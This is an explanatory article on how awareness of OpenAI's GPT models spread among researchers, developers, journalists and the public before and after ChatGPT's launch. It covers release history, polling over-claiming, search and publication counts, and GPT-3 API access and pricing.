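# Public and media awareness of large language models before and after ChatGPT

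## The GPT models and what counts as awareness of them

The GPT models are text-writing computer programs that the American company OpenAI has released since 2018. The best-known product built on them is ChatGPT, a chat website that OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. By then, researchers had been able to study GPT models for more than four years, and outside software developers had been building products on them for more than two. Most of the public became aware of the models later than both groups. People often use "awareness" to cover reading or searching about the technology, recognising a name, using a product, and knowing how it works, but the date of public awareness is different for each.

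### Language models, tokens and APIs

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to statistical methods of the 1990s, which predicted a word from the few words just before it. The model gives each possible next piece of text a probability. After "the cat sat on the", a reasonable model gives "mat" a high probability, "sofa" a lower one and "of" almost none. To write, the software picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues, 2023) likens models of this kind to autocomplete, the feature that finishes sentences on a phone.

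A model that predicts text well enough can answer questions, because the likeliest continuation of a question is often an answer. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, reported that a model trained only to predict the next word, on text from 8 million web pages, could also do some translation, summarising and question answering.

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are short runs of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 750-word article is roughly 1,000 tokens. OpenAI charges developers by the token.

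GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". "Generative" means that the model writes text, and "pre-trained" means that its makers train it on general text before anyone adapts it to a particular job. The transformer is a design for neural networks that researchers at Google published in 2017. It lets many processors share the training, which Kucharavy and colleagues credit with setting off a race to build larger models. Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the values adjusted during training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

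A large language model (LLM) is a language model with billions of parameters, trained on a very large body of text. There is no agreed minimum number of parameters. Zhao and colleagues mostly restrict themselves to models with more than 10 billion, which excludes GPT-2, although OpenAI already used the term "large language models" when it announced GPT-2. This loose definition makes it harder to count papers about LLMs by searching for the phrase.

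An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. Through OpenAI's API, a developer's software sends text to a model running on OpenAI's computers and gets text back, and the developer pays for the service. OpenAI (2020) described it as a "text in, text out" interface. The developer doesn't receive a copy of the model, and people who use the developer's product may see no sign of OpenAI.

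### The releases, and who could use them

"Release" meant something different almost every time.

- GPT, June 2018. OpenAI published the code and the model on GitHub, a site for sharing software, under a licence that let anyone reuse them. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 11 June. Running the model took programming skill.
- GPT-2, 14 February 2019. OpenAI announced the full model but released only a version less than a tenth of its size, because it feared that people would use the large one to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Larger versions followed in May and August, and OpenAI released the full model in November. Non-programmers had a way in from May 2019, when Adam King launched TalkToTransformer.com, a website for playing with the released versions, which OpenAI listed in its August update.
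- GPT-3, May and June 2020. OpenAI published a research paper in May and opened its API on 11 June as a private beta, a trial for invited users. People had to request access, and MIT Technology Review's article *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* described the company as "drip-feeding" the software to those it selected. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in the countries it supported.
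- GPT-3.5, 30 November 2022. The public met this model inside ChatGPT, which anyone with an account could use free of charge. According to OpenAI (2022), the model behind ChatGPT came from a series that had finished training early that year. AIwire (2022) pointed out that OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before.
- GPT-4, 14 March 2023, the date under which the software developer Willison (2023) recorded OpenAI's announcement. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT, could use it at once, while developers OpenAI sent to a waiting list.

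Access to the GPT models widened and narrowed from one release to the next. Any programmer could download the first GPT, whereas GPT-3 was at first open only to people OpenAI had approved, and GPT-4 went first to paying customers. ChatGPT stands out because people could use it without programming skills, approval or payment. Kucharavy and colleagues judge that until conversational models arrived, the technology's usefulness for daily tasks "remained unclear and niche", despite years of research.

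### Four senses of awareness

Attention is how much a group writes, publishes or searches about something, and researchers measure it by counting rather than by surveying people. For scientists, they usually count papers. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, searched titles and abstracts month by month for the exact phrases "language model" and "large language model". For journalists, researchers count news articles, and for the public they use search data. Counts are easy to make and reach back to 2018, before any pollster asked about GPT models. But a few people can produce a lot of the activity being counted. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier study of 3,098 articles on AI from four American and British outlets, of which a single journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200. A count by phrase also rises when writers adopt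 the phrase, even if they were already writing about the same thing in other words.

Name recognition is the share of people who say in a poll that they have heard of a named product or technology. It is the closest of the four to the ordinary meaning of "most people had heard of it", and unlike a count of articles or searches, it gives a share of the population. However, it is available only for times when a poll asked the question.

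Use is the share or number of people who have tried a product, whether or not they know what model runs it. The figures come from polls or from companies, and company figures may count something other than people. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), for example, reported that more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3 and that the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day. These figures don't show how many people were reading those words.

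Understanding means knowing what kind of thing the technology is and where it is used. Measuring it requires questions with right answers. A pollster can give people a list of everyday products and ask which rely on AI, or ask what happens inside a chatbot when someone types a question. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults on what happens inside a chatbot. Asking people whether they feel they understand is a weaker method, because a confident person can still be wrong. For example, Morning Consult's *The AI Frenzy Is Introducing Marketing Buzzwords That Consumers Don't Understand* (2023) found that American consumers were not confident about several common phrases for AI products.

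People can use a GPT model without having heard of it. Someone who played AI Dungeon in 2020, a game in which a GPT model writes the story around the player's typed moves, may never have heard of GPT-3. The Next Web (2020) named the game among the products using OpenAI's technology, but players did not need to know that. A player who had not heard of GPT-3 counts under use only, and would correctly answer "no" to a poll asking about it. The same thing happened on a larger scale in early 2023. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Bing Chat upgraded* reported that, when OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that people trying the new version of its Bing search engine had already been using the model, some for as long as six weeks. They could hardly have recognised the name of a model that OpenAI had not yet announced. Figures for use before ChatGPT are therefore of very little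 help in estimating how many people knew of the GPT models.

A reader who remembers a 2022 story about a "sentient" chatbot, but no product name, is harder to classify. The story concerned LaMDA, a Google system, so remembering it does not count as recognizing a GPT model. The article adds to news counts, and if the reader then searched for "sentient AI", that adds to search data for the phrase. In a poll, the result depends on the wording. The reader would say no if asked about LaMDA or GPT-3, but yes if asked about "computer programs that can hold a conversation". Name recognition is specific to the name asked about, so it is unsafe to apply a figure for "AI chatbots" to ChatGPT, or a figure for "artificial intelligence" to either. The story may also have increased the reader's attention without improving their understanding, by leaving them with a false belief about what such programs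 are.

Some poll respondents claim to have heard of things that do not exist. Under the definition above, they count as recognising the name, because the definition is based on what people say. Name recognition could instead be defined as having actually heard the name, but polls cannot observe that. It seems better to keep the definition that matches the data and ask how much polls overestimate the number of people who have heard the name.

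### Over-claiming in polls

Survey researchers call this behaviour over-claiming, and they measure it by including invented items among real ones. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* (Keller, Bieleke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a test of scientific knowledge, in which people can legitimately claim to be familiar with photons or asteroids but not with "cholerine" or "plates of parallax", which are made up.

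A study of soft drinks shows how much the form of a question affects the number of people who claim to know a brand. The research firms Potentia and Brand Potential asked more than 9,600 people in eight countries about an invented brand, "Fizzora". Potentia's *Investigating Brand Awareness* reports that when respondents ticked the brands they recognised on a list, between 2% (Germany) and 17% (Saudi Arabia) claimed to know Fizzora. When others had to describe their relationship with each brand in turn, on a scale from regular purchase to never having heard of it, the share ranged from 21% in Britain to 67% in China. Asking people to be honest made little difference. Knight, who designed the survey, suggests in *Brand awareness is a CMO's most important metric* that people who are unsure say "yes" when a question offers no "not sure" option, and that in some countries people also do so to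 save face.

The same problem occurs in surveys about politicians. In the 2016 Welsh Election Study, 12% of those shown the name picked the non-existent "Elwyn Davies" as one of Wales's members of the European Parliament. According to Cardiff University's *‘Fictitious’ politician one of Wales’ most recognised MEPs* (2016), that put him ahead of three of the four real members, while the other three invented names drew 5% each. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Gherghina and Tap (2022) used a probability sample of 1,106 Romanians, drawn at random from nearly the whole population. Interviewers asked how much people liked nine party leaders, the last of them invented. Slightly more than 55% said they did not know him, and the rest gave him a score. Asking for an opinion probably led more people to answer as if they knew him than a plain "have you heard of him?" would have.

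Many people who overstate what they know are not lying. In the experiment in *Know the name, forget the exposure*, people who heard an invented brand name once could believe a day later that the brand existed, because the name felt familiar and they had forgotten why. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* found that people who rate their own expertise highly over-claim more, which may matter for polls about technology. People can also over-report use. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* recounts research on drug surveys in which 4% of respondents reported taking a drug that did not exist.

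A little arithmetic shows what this does to a poll about ChatGPT. Let *t* be the share of adults who have truly heard of it, and *f* the share of the remainder who say they have anyway. If everyone who has heard of it says so, the poll will report

*t* + *f*(1 − *t*).

If the true share is exactly half, the poll will show 52.5% when *f* is 5%, the rate for most of the invented Welsh names. It will show 56% when *f* is 12%, as for Elwyn Davies, and 60.5% when *f* is 21%, the British figure for Fizzora in the more detailed format. Rates for soft drinks and politicians may not carry over to a chatbot, so these results are only a rough guide to the size of the error. They suggest that a result a few points above half doesn't settle whether most people have heard of a product, and that a result of 10% for a little-known product could be mostly false claims of awareness. Comparisons over time are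 safer if the pollster keeps the question the same.

### Search data and news counts

Google Trends, Google's free tool for search data, is the most common source for claims about public interest, and it is easy to misread. It shows relative search interest rather than the number of searches. Google takes a sample of searches, calculates the chosen term's share of all searches in a given place and time, and rescales the shares to run from 0 to 100. Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* explains that 100 marks the highest point in the period the user selected. If the user selects a longer period with a higher peak, every other value shrinks.

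In an invented example, searches for "GPT" peaked at 4 per million in July 2020, fell to 2 per million by June 2022, and peaked again at 400 per million in April 2023.

| Month | Searches per million | Trends value if the period ends in October 2022 | Trends value if the period ends in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 4 | 100 | 1 |
| June 2022 | 2 | 50 | below 1 |
| April 2023 | 400 | outside the period | 100 |

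The 2020 search data are the same in both columns and look different only because they are graphed with different periods. The July 2020 peak was real but small. The longer graph makes it look as if nobody searched for GPT before ChatGPT, while the shorter one makes the peak look dramatic. Adding a more popular term to the same graph flattens the first term in the same way. Google recommends comparing a term with something familiar, such as a food or the weather, to get a sense of scale.

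The scale also limits how large a surge Trends can show. Ryazanov and colleagues write that Trends shows interest in AI after the launch of ChatGPT reaching levels "several orders of magnitude higher" than the year before. In whole numbers from 1 to 100, the largest ratio the graph can display is a hundred to one, or two orders of magnitude. The rise was steep, but such a graph cannot support their claim.

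Low values in Google Trends need particular caution. Google shows rare terms as 0 and adds random noise to protect privacy, so small spikes in a rarely used term, such as "GPT-2" or "GPT-3" in their early years, may not correspond to any searches. Results for "GPT" alone can also include searches for a liver enzyme or a way of partitioning a hard disk, which share the name. Google warns against treating Trends as a poll. It records searches regardless of people's reasons for making them, and misses everyone who heard about ChatGPT but never looked it up.

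News counts depend on which outlets a database includes. Ryazanov and colleagues wanted to study the coverage that ordinary readers see, so they took a ranking of the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription. This removed the New York Times and the Washington Post and left 18 sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. The New York Times was the main source in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies of AI in the news. Its readership differs from that of the free sites, so there is no reason to expect counts from the two to have the same totals or peaks.

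Data cleaning matters about as much. Ryazanov and colleagues found 15,539 articles, then removed 4,827 duplicates and near-duplicates, 4,525 pages that did not mention AI in the body, and 132 articles in other languages, which left 6,055. Another team could reasonably have kept the reprints, arguing that each reaches new readers, and reported a much larger number. Ryazanov and colleagues also mention signs that Google, which they used to find the articles, favours recent material. If so, the method would exaggerate growth. For these reasons, a change within one database is more informative than a comparison of totals between two.

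### A threshold for broad public awareness

Broad public awareness here means that more than half of a country's adults say they have heard of the product at all. Half is a convention that matches the ordinary meaning of "most people". The figure has to be for a named country, since a product can be familiar in one and barely known in another. A probability sample is better evidence than a panel of volunteers who signed up online, because those volunteers all use the internet and may have come across a new website sooner than their neighbours.

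The words "at all" matter because most pollsters offer graded answers. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion on AI in eight countries, asked people how much they knew about AI and offered five answers. Three were for people who knew something, from "a lot" down to "a little", one was for people who knew only the term, and one was for people who had never heard of it. The line between aware and unaware could be drawn between any two of these answers. Under the definition above, someone who has heard of AI but knows nothing about it counts as aware.

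A stricter definition of awareness gives a later date, or at the earliest the same one. Everyone who has heard a lot about ChatGPT has also heard of it, so the share answering "a lot" cannot pass one half before the share who have heard anything does. The delay depends on how many people stay at "a little", and it can be long, as it has been for AI as a whole. *Validating an Instrument for Teachers' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2024) reports that in a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 90% had heard of AI, but only about a third reported extensive knowledge and could identify every use of AI on the survey's list. The one-third figure is rough because this summary combines a self-report with a test. Still, more than sixty years after the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in the 1950s, AI had passed the looser threshold by a wide margin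 and was far short of the stricter one.

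## How researchers' attention grew

Computer scientists who work on human language were paying attention to language models years before ChatGPT. Several teams have counted these researchers' papers on language models, and every count rises before the launch and rises further after it. The counts differ in how steep the later rise is, mostly because the teams used different rules for deciding which papers are about language models.

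### From BERT to GPT-3

The growth began in 2018 with the first GPT and with BERT, which Google released in October. Both are transformers, but BERT learns by filling in missing words instead of continuing a text. It is of little use for writing but works well for jobs such as sorting documents or finding the answer to a question in a passage, and researchers could download it and adapt it to their own task. They call it a language model even though it does not predict the next word, so counts of language-model papers from these years include a great deal of work on BERT.

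Natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, underwent a "paradigm shift" in 2018, according to *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2023). The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the field's main conferences and keeps an archive of papers, the ACL Anthology. By 2021, 46.7% of papers in the Anthology cited the language model BERT, according to *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023), and no earlier method had drawn in so much of the field.

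The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 changed what researchers meant by a large model. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT. It could also perform a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues say GPT-2 could not do well. They write that researchers coined the term "large language model" for models of this size, though OpenAI had already used the term for GPT-2.

Two counts cover the years before and after ChatGPT's launch. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, searched the full text of 7,650 papers from ten NLP conferences for "language model" and its common abbreviations. Papers for the July 2020 ACL conference were submitted before the GPT-3 paper appeared, and 35% of them used at least one of these terms. The table shows their figures for EMNLP, another of the field's main conferences.

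Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made the other count, in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*. They used a small language model to classify whether each of 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer science conferences was about LLMs, based on its title and abstract. This method finds papers that don't use the usual phrases, but the researchers don't report checking the model's classifications against those of human readers.

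| Year | EMNLP papers that mention language models | LLM papers at 77 conferences | Change in LLM papers on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | not counted | 503 | not available |
| 2020 | 45% | 1,105 | +120% |
| 2021 | 54% | 1,595 | +44% |
| 2022 | 69% | 2,027 | +27% |
| 2023 | 84% | 3,854 | +90% |
| 2024 | not counted | 7,109 | +84% |

The NLP conference EMNLP met in December 2022, days after ChatGPT opened, so its papers were finished before the launch. More than two thirds of them mentioned language models. That share rose by about 15 percentage points in both the year before the launch and the year after it. The launch did not produce a visible jump among NLP specialists, although the share had less room to grow by then.

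Researchers' attention to LLMs grew across computer science as a whole. In Xia and colleagues' figures, the number of LLM papers almost doubled in 2023. They write that a sharp increase began in 2022, but their figures show slower growth that year than in any other. Some of the work published in 2023 must date from before ChatGPT launched, because conferences accept papers months before they meet. Xia and colleagues found about 5,200 LLM papers from 2019 to 2022, a substantial literature for a technology that most people had not yet heard of.

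A survey taken six months before the launch gives an idea of what the specialists thought. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked active NLP researchers for their views in May and June 2022. They counted as active anyone who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. They did not ask whether respondents had heard of GPT-3, and the questions take a working knowledge of such models for granted. Some of the results were:

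- 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.
- 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, a term the survey left respondents to define.
- 73% thought that automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
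- 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents had guessed, on average, that 47% would agree.

These answers come from 327 people, about 5% of those eligible. Of these, 58% were American, compared with 35% of ACL members, and 37% had found the survey through Twitter. People who follow research arguments on Twitter are probably more interested in large models than their colleagues, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. The paper counts, which don't depend on who chose to answer, also show that specialists were already paying close attention. Unlike the counts, the survey shows that they disagreed about what the models amounted to and that few expected scale alone to be enough.

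### The 21-fold jump and the change of vocabulary

Zhao and colleagues found a much steeper rise when they counted exact phrases on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, usually before a journal or conference has reviewed it. The average for "large language model" rose from 0.40 papers a day before ChatGPT to 8.58 a day after it, or about 21 times as many.

Part of the rise may be a change of wording, because the phrase "large language model" was new. A researcher who tested GPT-3 on summarising in 2021 might have written "pre-trained language model", "transformer" or just "GPT-3" in the abstract, but would very likely have written "large language model" for the same kind of test in 2023. The count would then rise from zero to one even though the researcher was doing the same kind of work.

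Zhao and colleagues' parallel count of papers containing "language model" supports the objection. It starts in June 2018, while their count for "large language model" starts in October 2019, because work on language models is older than the longer phrase. Zhu and Rzeszotarski read the parallel count as rising from fewer than 400 papers before 2019 to around 10,000 in 2023, a climb spread over five years. If "large language model" appeared in an average of 0.40 papers a day from October 2019, it had appeared in only about 460 by the time ChatGPT was released.

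Estimating how much of the jump came from a change in vocabulary requires a count that depends less on a single phrase. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) provide one in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*. They started with all 418,000 papers posted to arXiv's computer science and statistics sections between 1 January 2018 and 7 September 2023. They kept the 16,979 whose title or abstract contained at least one of twelve terms: "language model", "foundation model" and the names of ten models or model families, including BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. They included old terms as well as new ones to avoid undercounting papers from the early years. One of them read a random sample of 169 papers and judged 153 definitely relevant, 15 somewhat relevant and one irrelevant.

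Their breakdown of the 2023 papers by type of author implies that about 6,400 of the 16,979 date from 2023, which leaves about 10,500 for the five years before. That is roughly 26 papers a day against 6, a rise of about four and a half times. In the same collection and over the same dates, the words "large language" became 21.5 times as frequent in abstracts. The phrase therefore grew nearly five times as much as the literature it describes:

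21.5 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 4.8.

On this estimate, the number of papers on language models and authors' use of the phrase grew by similar factors, which multiply to give the increase of about 21 times.

This split is rough and could be adjusted in either direction. Part of the second factor is a real change of subject, because researchers were moving from BERT to much larger models and needed a word for them. Movva and colleagues found that BERT and related methods of representing text fell from 7.7% of the papers they studied before 2023 to 2.2% in 2023. But the first factor compares 2023 with an average that includes 2018, when there were few papers on these models. Growth from 2022 alone would be smaller, and the conference count by Xia and colleagues rose only 1.9 times from 2022 to 2023. It seems fair to say that the amount of research grew between two and five times, and that the 21-fold figure is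 better evidence of how fast a term caught on.

Researchers' vocabulary had also started to change before ChatGPT. Zhu and Rzeszotarski counted how often each paper used "language model" or its abbreviations. Until the end of 2021, the average number of mentions rose in step with the share of papers that used the terms at all. From 2022 it rose faster, and by EMNLP 2023 it was 168% above the level expected from that share, at about 27 mentions per paper compared with about 4 in 2020. Over the same period, authors named particular models no more often than before, so the increase was in statements about language models in general.

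### Week by week in 2023

The Natural Language Learning Group, a German research team, followed the surge in more detail in two quarterly reports. In the first, Eger, Leiter and colleagues (2023) examined 20,843 papers posted to arXiv's language and machine learning sections from January to June 2023. In January, fewer than 2% mentioned ChatGPT in the title or abstract. That share peaked at 6% in late March. The share mentioning LLMs overtook it in mid-April and reached almost 12% in the week of 21 May.

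In the second, Zhang, Kostikova and colleagues (2023) covered January to September and found that only 3.5% of papers mentioned ChatGPT in late March, with a peak of 4.25% in late May. Two changes in method can explain the difference. The researchers added the artificial intelligence and computer vision sections, which helped bring the total to 47,331 papers. Vision papers had less reason to mention ChatGPT, so including them lowered the percentage. The researchers also smoothed the curve, which flattens a peak that lasts a week or two, so a slightly higher stretch in May replaced the March peak as the maximum.

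The wider pool of papers and the smoothing should have lowered the figure for LLMs too, but the figure for late May rose from almost 12% in the first report to nearly 17.5% in the second. The exact levels in both reports therefore deserve some caution. Both reports show that mentions of ChatGPT by name levelled off within months, while LLMs kept spreading as a general subject. By late September, almost 15% of papers mentioned LLMs and about 2.5% mentioned ChatGPT.

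A conference deadline explains the May peak. Authors with papers at that year's ACL conference had to submit final versions that week, and many posted them to arXiv at the same time. Zhang and colleagues checked the notes authors attached to their papers and found that about a quarter of the week's language papers mentioned ACL. Because weekly paper counts partly follow the conference calendar, a single high week is weak evidence of researchers' interest.

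### From 2024 to 2026

Researchers' attention to LLMs did not fall after 2023. For *LLLMs*, a survey of research on the limitations of LLMs, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected almost 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, filtered them by keyword, and had a language model read the remaining abstracts. By late 2024, about 75% of the papers from ACL venues and just over 30% of those from four arXiv sections involved LLMs. The share reached about 80% in arXiv's language section in early 2025 but stayed below 20% in computer vision and machine learning. About a quarter of the papers counted under ACL are from ICLR, a machine learning conference that the team included for its many LLM papers.

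Kostikova and colleagues also report that the share in the ACL group grew more than fivefold from 2022, which implies a starting point of around 15%. Zhu and Rzeszotarski found a much higher share, 69%, at EMNLP 2022, but they counted every paper that mentions a language model anywhere, even in passing and even if the model is BERT. The 15% covers only papers that mention LLMs in the title or abstract. Before the launch, then, most NLP papers mentioned language models, but only a minority featured large ones prominently.

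ACL papers have also become a less complete measure of NLP researchers' attention. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracks where active NLP researchers publish. ACL venues published about 80% of these researchers' papers from 2015 to 2020 and 63% by 2025, while the share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% to 31%.

LLMs have become a common research subject outside NLP, but not the dominant one. Among the 2024 conference papers that Xia and colleagues examined, LLM papers made up more than 60% at NLP conferences, around 20% at machine learning conferences, slightly more than 10% at human-computer interaction conferences and around 10% in computer systems research. Theoretical computer science had the lowest share.

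### Who arrived after the launch

In 2023, LLM research grew fastest in fields where LLMs had previously drawn little interest. Movva and colleagues found that in arXiv's Computers and Society section, which covers subjects such as education, ethics and law, LLM papers rose from 0.8% of the total before 2023 to 16% in 2023. This 20-fold rise is so large mainly because the section started from almost nothing. The language section gained more in percentage points, going from 29% to 55%.

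Of the 5,542 people who were first author of an LLM paper in 2023, 49.5% had never co-authored a paper in arXiv's language section. Among these newcomers, 57% had posted earlier arXiv papers in other fields, most often computer vision or machine learning, and the other 43% had no earlier paper there at all. The study's abstract describes all the newcomers as coming from other fields of computer science, which fits only some of them. Movva and colleagues take those with no earlier arXiv paper to be junior researchers, but some may have come from disciplines that don't use arXiv.

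Newcomers already made up 41% of first authors in 2022. Their share rose in 2023, after four years of staying flat or falling, to a level it had reached only once before, in 2018, when BERT appeared. Their share of last authors also rose in 2023, from 29% to 39%. In computer science the last author is usually the senior person on a paper, so both the heads of research groups and their students were changing direction.

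The newcomers mostly used the models in their own fields. The language section held 39% of their LLM papers, compared with 66% of those by authors who had published there before. The newcomers wrote more on software, security, robotics and the uses of ChatGPT, while the experienced authors wrote more on how the models work and how to test them.

The effect of the launch is even clearer outside computer science. In *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall*, Li, Dinh and colleagues (2024) gathered 59,293 LLM papers published between October 2018 and September 2024 from OpenAlex, a database covering all disciplines. They compared these with random samples of machine learning papers and of papers on neither subject. The number of LLM papers rose steeply after ChatGPT, while the machine learning sample grew modestly and the other sample hardly changed, so general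 growth in publishing can't explain the rise. After computer science, medicine contributed the most LLM papers, followed by social science and engineering. For many researchers in those three fields, as for the general public, ChatGPT was probably the first language model they had reason to notice.

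## How developers got access, and what it cost

Researchers could download GPT-2 and BERT, but OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its API. Outside developers needed OpenAI's approval to use it until November 2021, and they had to pay for it from October 2020. Access became easier and prices fell over the next two and a half years, and some people credit the lower prices with bringing the technology to the public.

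### The private beta of 2020

When it opened the API on 11 June 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models. The income would help pay for its research. Few organisations apart from large companies could have afforded to run the models themselves. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, but could not take back a published model.

Several companies had tried the API before the launch. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists the study-aid company Quizlet, the discussion site Reddit and Replika, which makes a chatbot companion. Everyone else had to apply, and OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by 22 September (OpenAI, 2020). A separate programme for academics drew tens of thousands more, and OpenAI at first admitted very few of those applicants. Synced (2020) reported that Gary Marcus,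 a New York University professor and critic of GPT-3, had asked repeatedly for access and was still waiting in August.

Developers with access still needed OpenAI's approval before releasing an app to the public. Reviewers asked who would use the app, how people might misuse it and how open-ended it was. OpenAI considered apps that let people generate any text they liked "especially susceptible to misuse". It saw less risk in apps that limited the topic or length of the text, or that kept a person in charge of the output. A general chatbot fits these criteria badly because people can ask it for anything.

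Most people in the technology industry saw GPT-3 only through the few who had access. These users posted their results on Twitter from early July, and AIhub, a website about AI research, collected some of the posts. On 6 July Kevin Lacker shared an account of giving GPT-3 a Turing test, which checks whether a program's answers can pass for a person's. A week later the web developer Sharif Shameem wrote that he had needed only two examples to show GPT-3 what he wanted. On 22 July Amjad Masad, who had only just received access, announced a tool that explains code. MIT Technology Review described another of Shameem's demonstrations, in which he asked for "a button that looks like a watermelon" and GPT-3 wrote the web code for one.

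The posts spread fast within a limited circle. That July, deliprao wrote in *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype* that GPT-3 had gone viral "at least in Tech Twitter". The posts also made the model look more reliable than it was. In *GPT-3*, a review of the model's commercial prospects, Dale (2020) noted that many users ran the same prompt several times and showed only the best result. Dale cited the independent writer Gwern Branwen's estimate that getting a piece of fiction worth showing took about five attempts with GPT-3, compared with 100 with GPT-2. Readers without access couldn't run the prompts to see how typical the results were.

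### The first paid plans

At the launch, The Next Web reported that the beta would be free for two months, but OpenAI charged nothing until 1 October. In early September it told beta users what the API would cost, and Branwen posted the details on Reddit. OpenAI then confirmed the starting date and the names of the four plans to Tech Monitor (2020). The prices come from the message to users.

- Explore was free for three months or 100,000 tokens, whichever ran out first.
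- Create cost $100 a month for 2 million tokens.
- Build cost $400 a month for 10 million tokens.
- Scale was for larger customers, who negotiated their own price.

A customer who used the whole allowance therefore paid 5 cents per 1,000 tokens on Create and 4 cents on Build. Beyond the allowance, the rate was 8 cents on Create and 6 cents on Build, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain’t cheap*. Customers paid for both the text they sent and the text they got back.

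Dale noted that comparable software subscriptions usually cost less than $50 a month, and thought GPT-3's subscription plans would shut out "all but the keenest lone researchers". But nothing quite like GPT-3 was on sale, and the price looked low beside the estimated $4.6 million of computing needed to train the model once. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, worried that the plans favoured established companies over startups, according to Synced's *Is OpenAI’s GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* (2020).

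The developer Murat Ayfer ran Philosopher AI, a free website where visitors typed a word or phrase and GPT-3 wrote a short philosophical text about it. In a Reddit post quoted by Synced, Ayfer estimated that the site had used 400 million tokens in two or three weeks and would cost at least $4,000 a month. That estimate was too low, since 400 million tokens cost $16,000 at the Build plan's rate of 4 cents per 1,000. Ayfer later told Tech Monitor that the bill would have been close to $18,000 for the 850,000 queries so far. Ayfer was looking into charging visitors, but thought only some people would pay five or ten cents for the summary of an article.

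### Open sign-up and lower prices

When OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, it attributed the change to better safeguards, such as a free filter for unsafe text, and not to lower costs. Developers still needed approval to launch an app, and OpenAI banned several categories of text, including adult content and political campaigning. OpenAI ended the pre-launch review in the months before March 2023, when its *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* listed the removal among recent changes.

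By the summer of 2022 OpenAI was charging 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. It cut the price to 2 cents on 1 September, as announced on its developer forum (Angela, 2022, *The OpenAI API is now more affordable*). Ada, the fastest and cheapest model, went from 0.08 cents to 0.04. The cut did not apply to models that developers had trained further on their own examples, which one forum member called "the real wallet eaters". Archived copies of OpenAI's price list show Davinci still at 2 cents on 29 September 2022 (OpenAI, 2022, *Pricing*) and on 15 January 2023, after ChatGPT's launch (OpenAI, 2023, *Pricing*).

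Angela attributed the price cut to work that had made the models cheaper to run. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is reducing the price of the GPT-3 API* linked it to a growing market with more competitors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*, one rival, Eteria, offered access to BLOOM, an openly published model about the size of GPT-3, for 4 cents per 1,000 tokens. That undercut OpenAI's old price but not its new one.

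The largest price cut came on 1 March 2023, when OpenAI put the model behind ChatGPT into the API under the name gpt-3.5-turbo. It cost 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of the existing GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI said it had reduced the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% since December and was passing the savings on.

The best model was expensive again within two weeks. An archived copy of OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023) from 17 March lists GPT-4 at 3 cents per 1,000 prompt tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens. The 30-fold fall from 6 cents to 0.2 cents was therefore in the price of a GPT-3-level model. A developer who always wanted the strongest model paid about as much in late March 2023 as in early 2022.

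### The cost of a 750-word exchange

If a question and its answer total 750 words, or about 1,000 tokens, a free service that handles a million such exchanges daily uses a billion tokens a day. The table shows what a developer would have paid for the strongest model at list prices.

| Prices from | Model | One exchange | A million exchanges a day | The same for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2020 | GPT-3 | 4 to 8 cents | $40,000 to $80,000 | $15 million to $29 million |
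| Before September 2022 | GPT-3 (Davinci) | 6 cents | $60,000 | $22 million |
| 1 September 2022 | GPT-3 (Davinci) | 2 cents | $20,000 | $7.3 million |
| 1 March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.2 cents | $2,000 | $730,000 |
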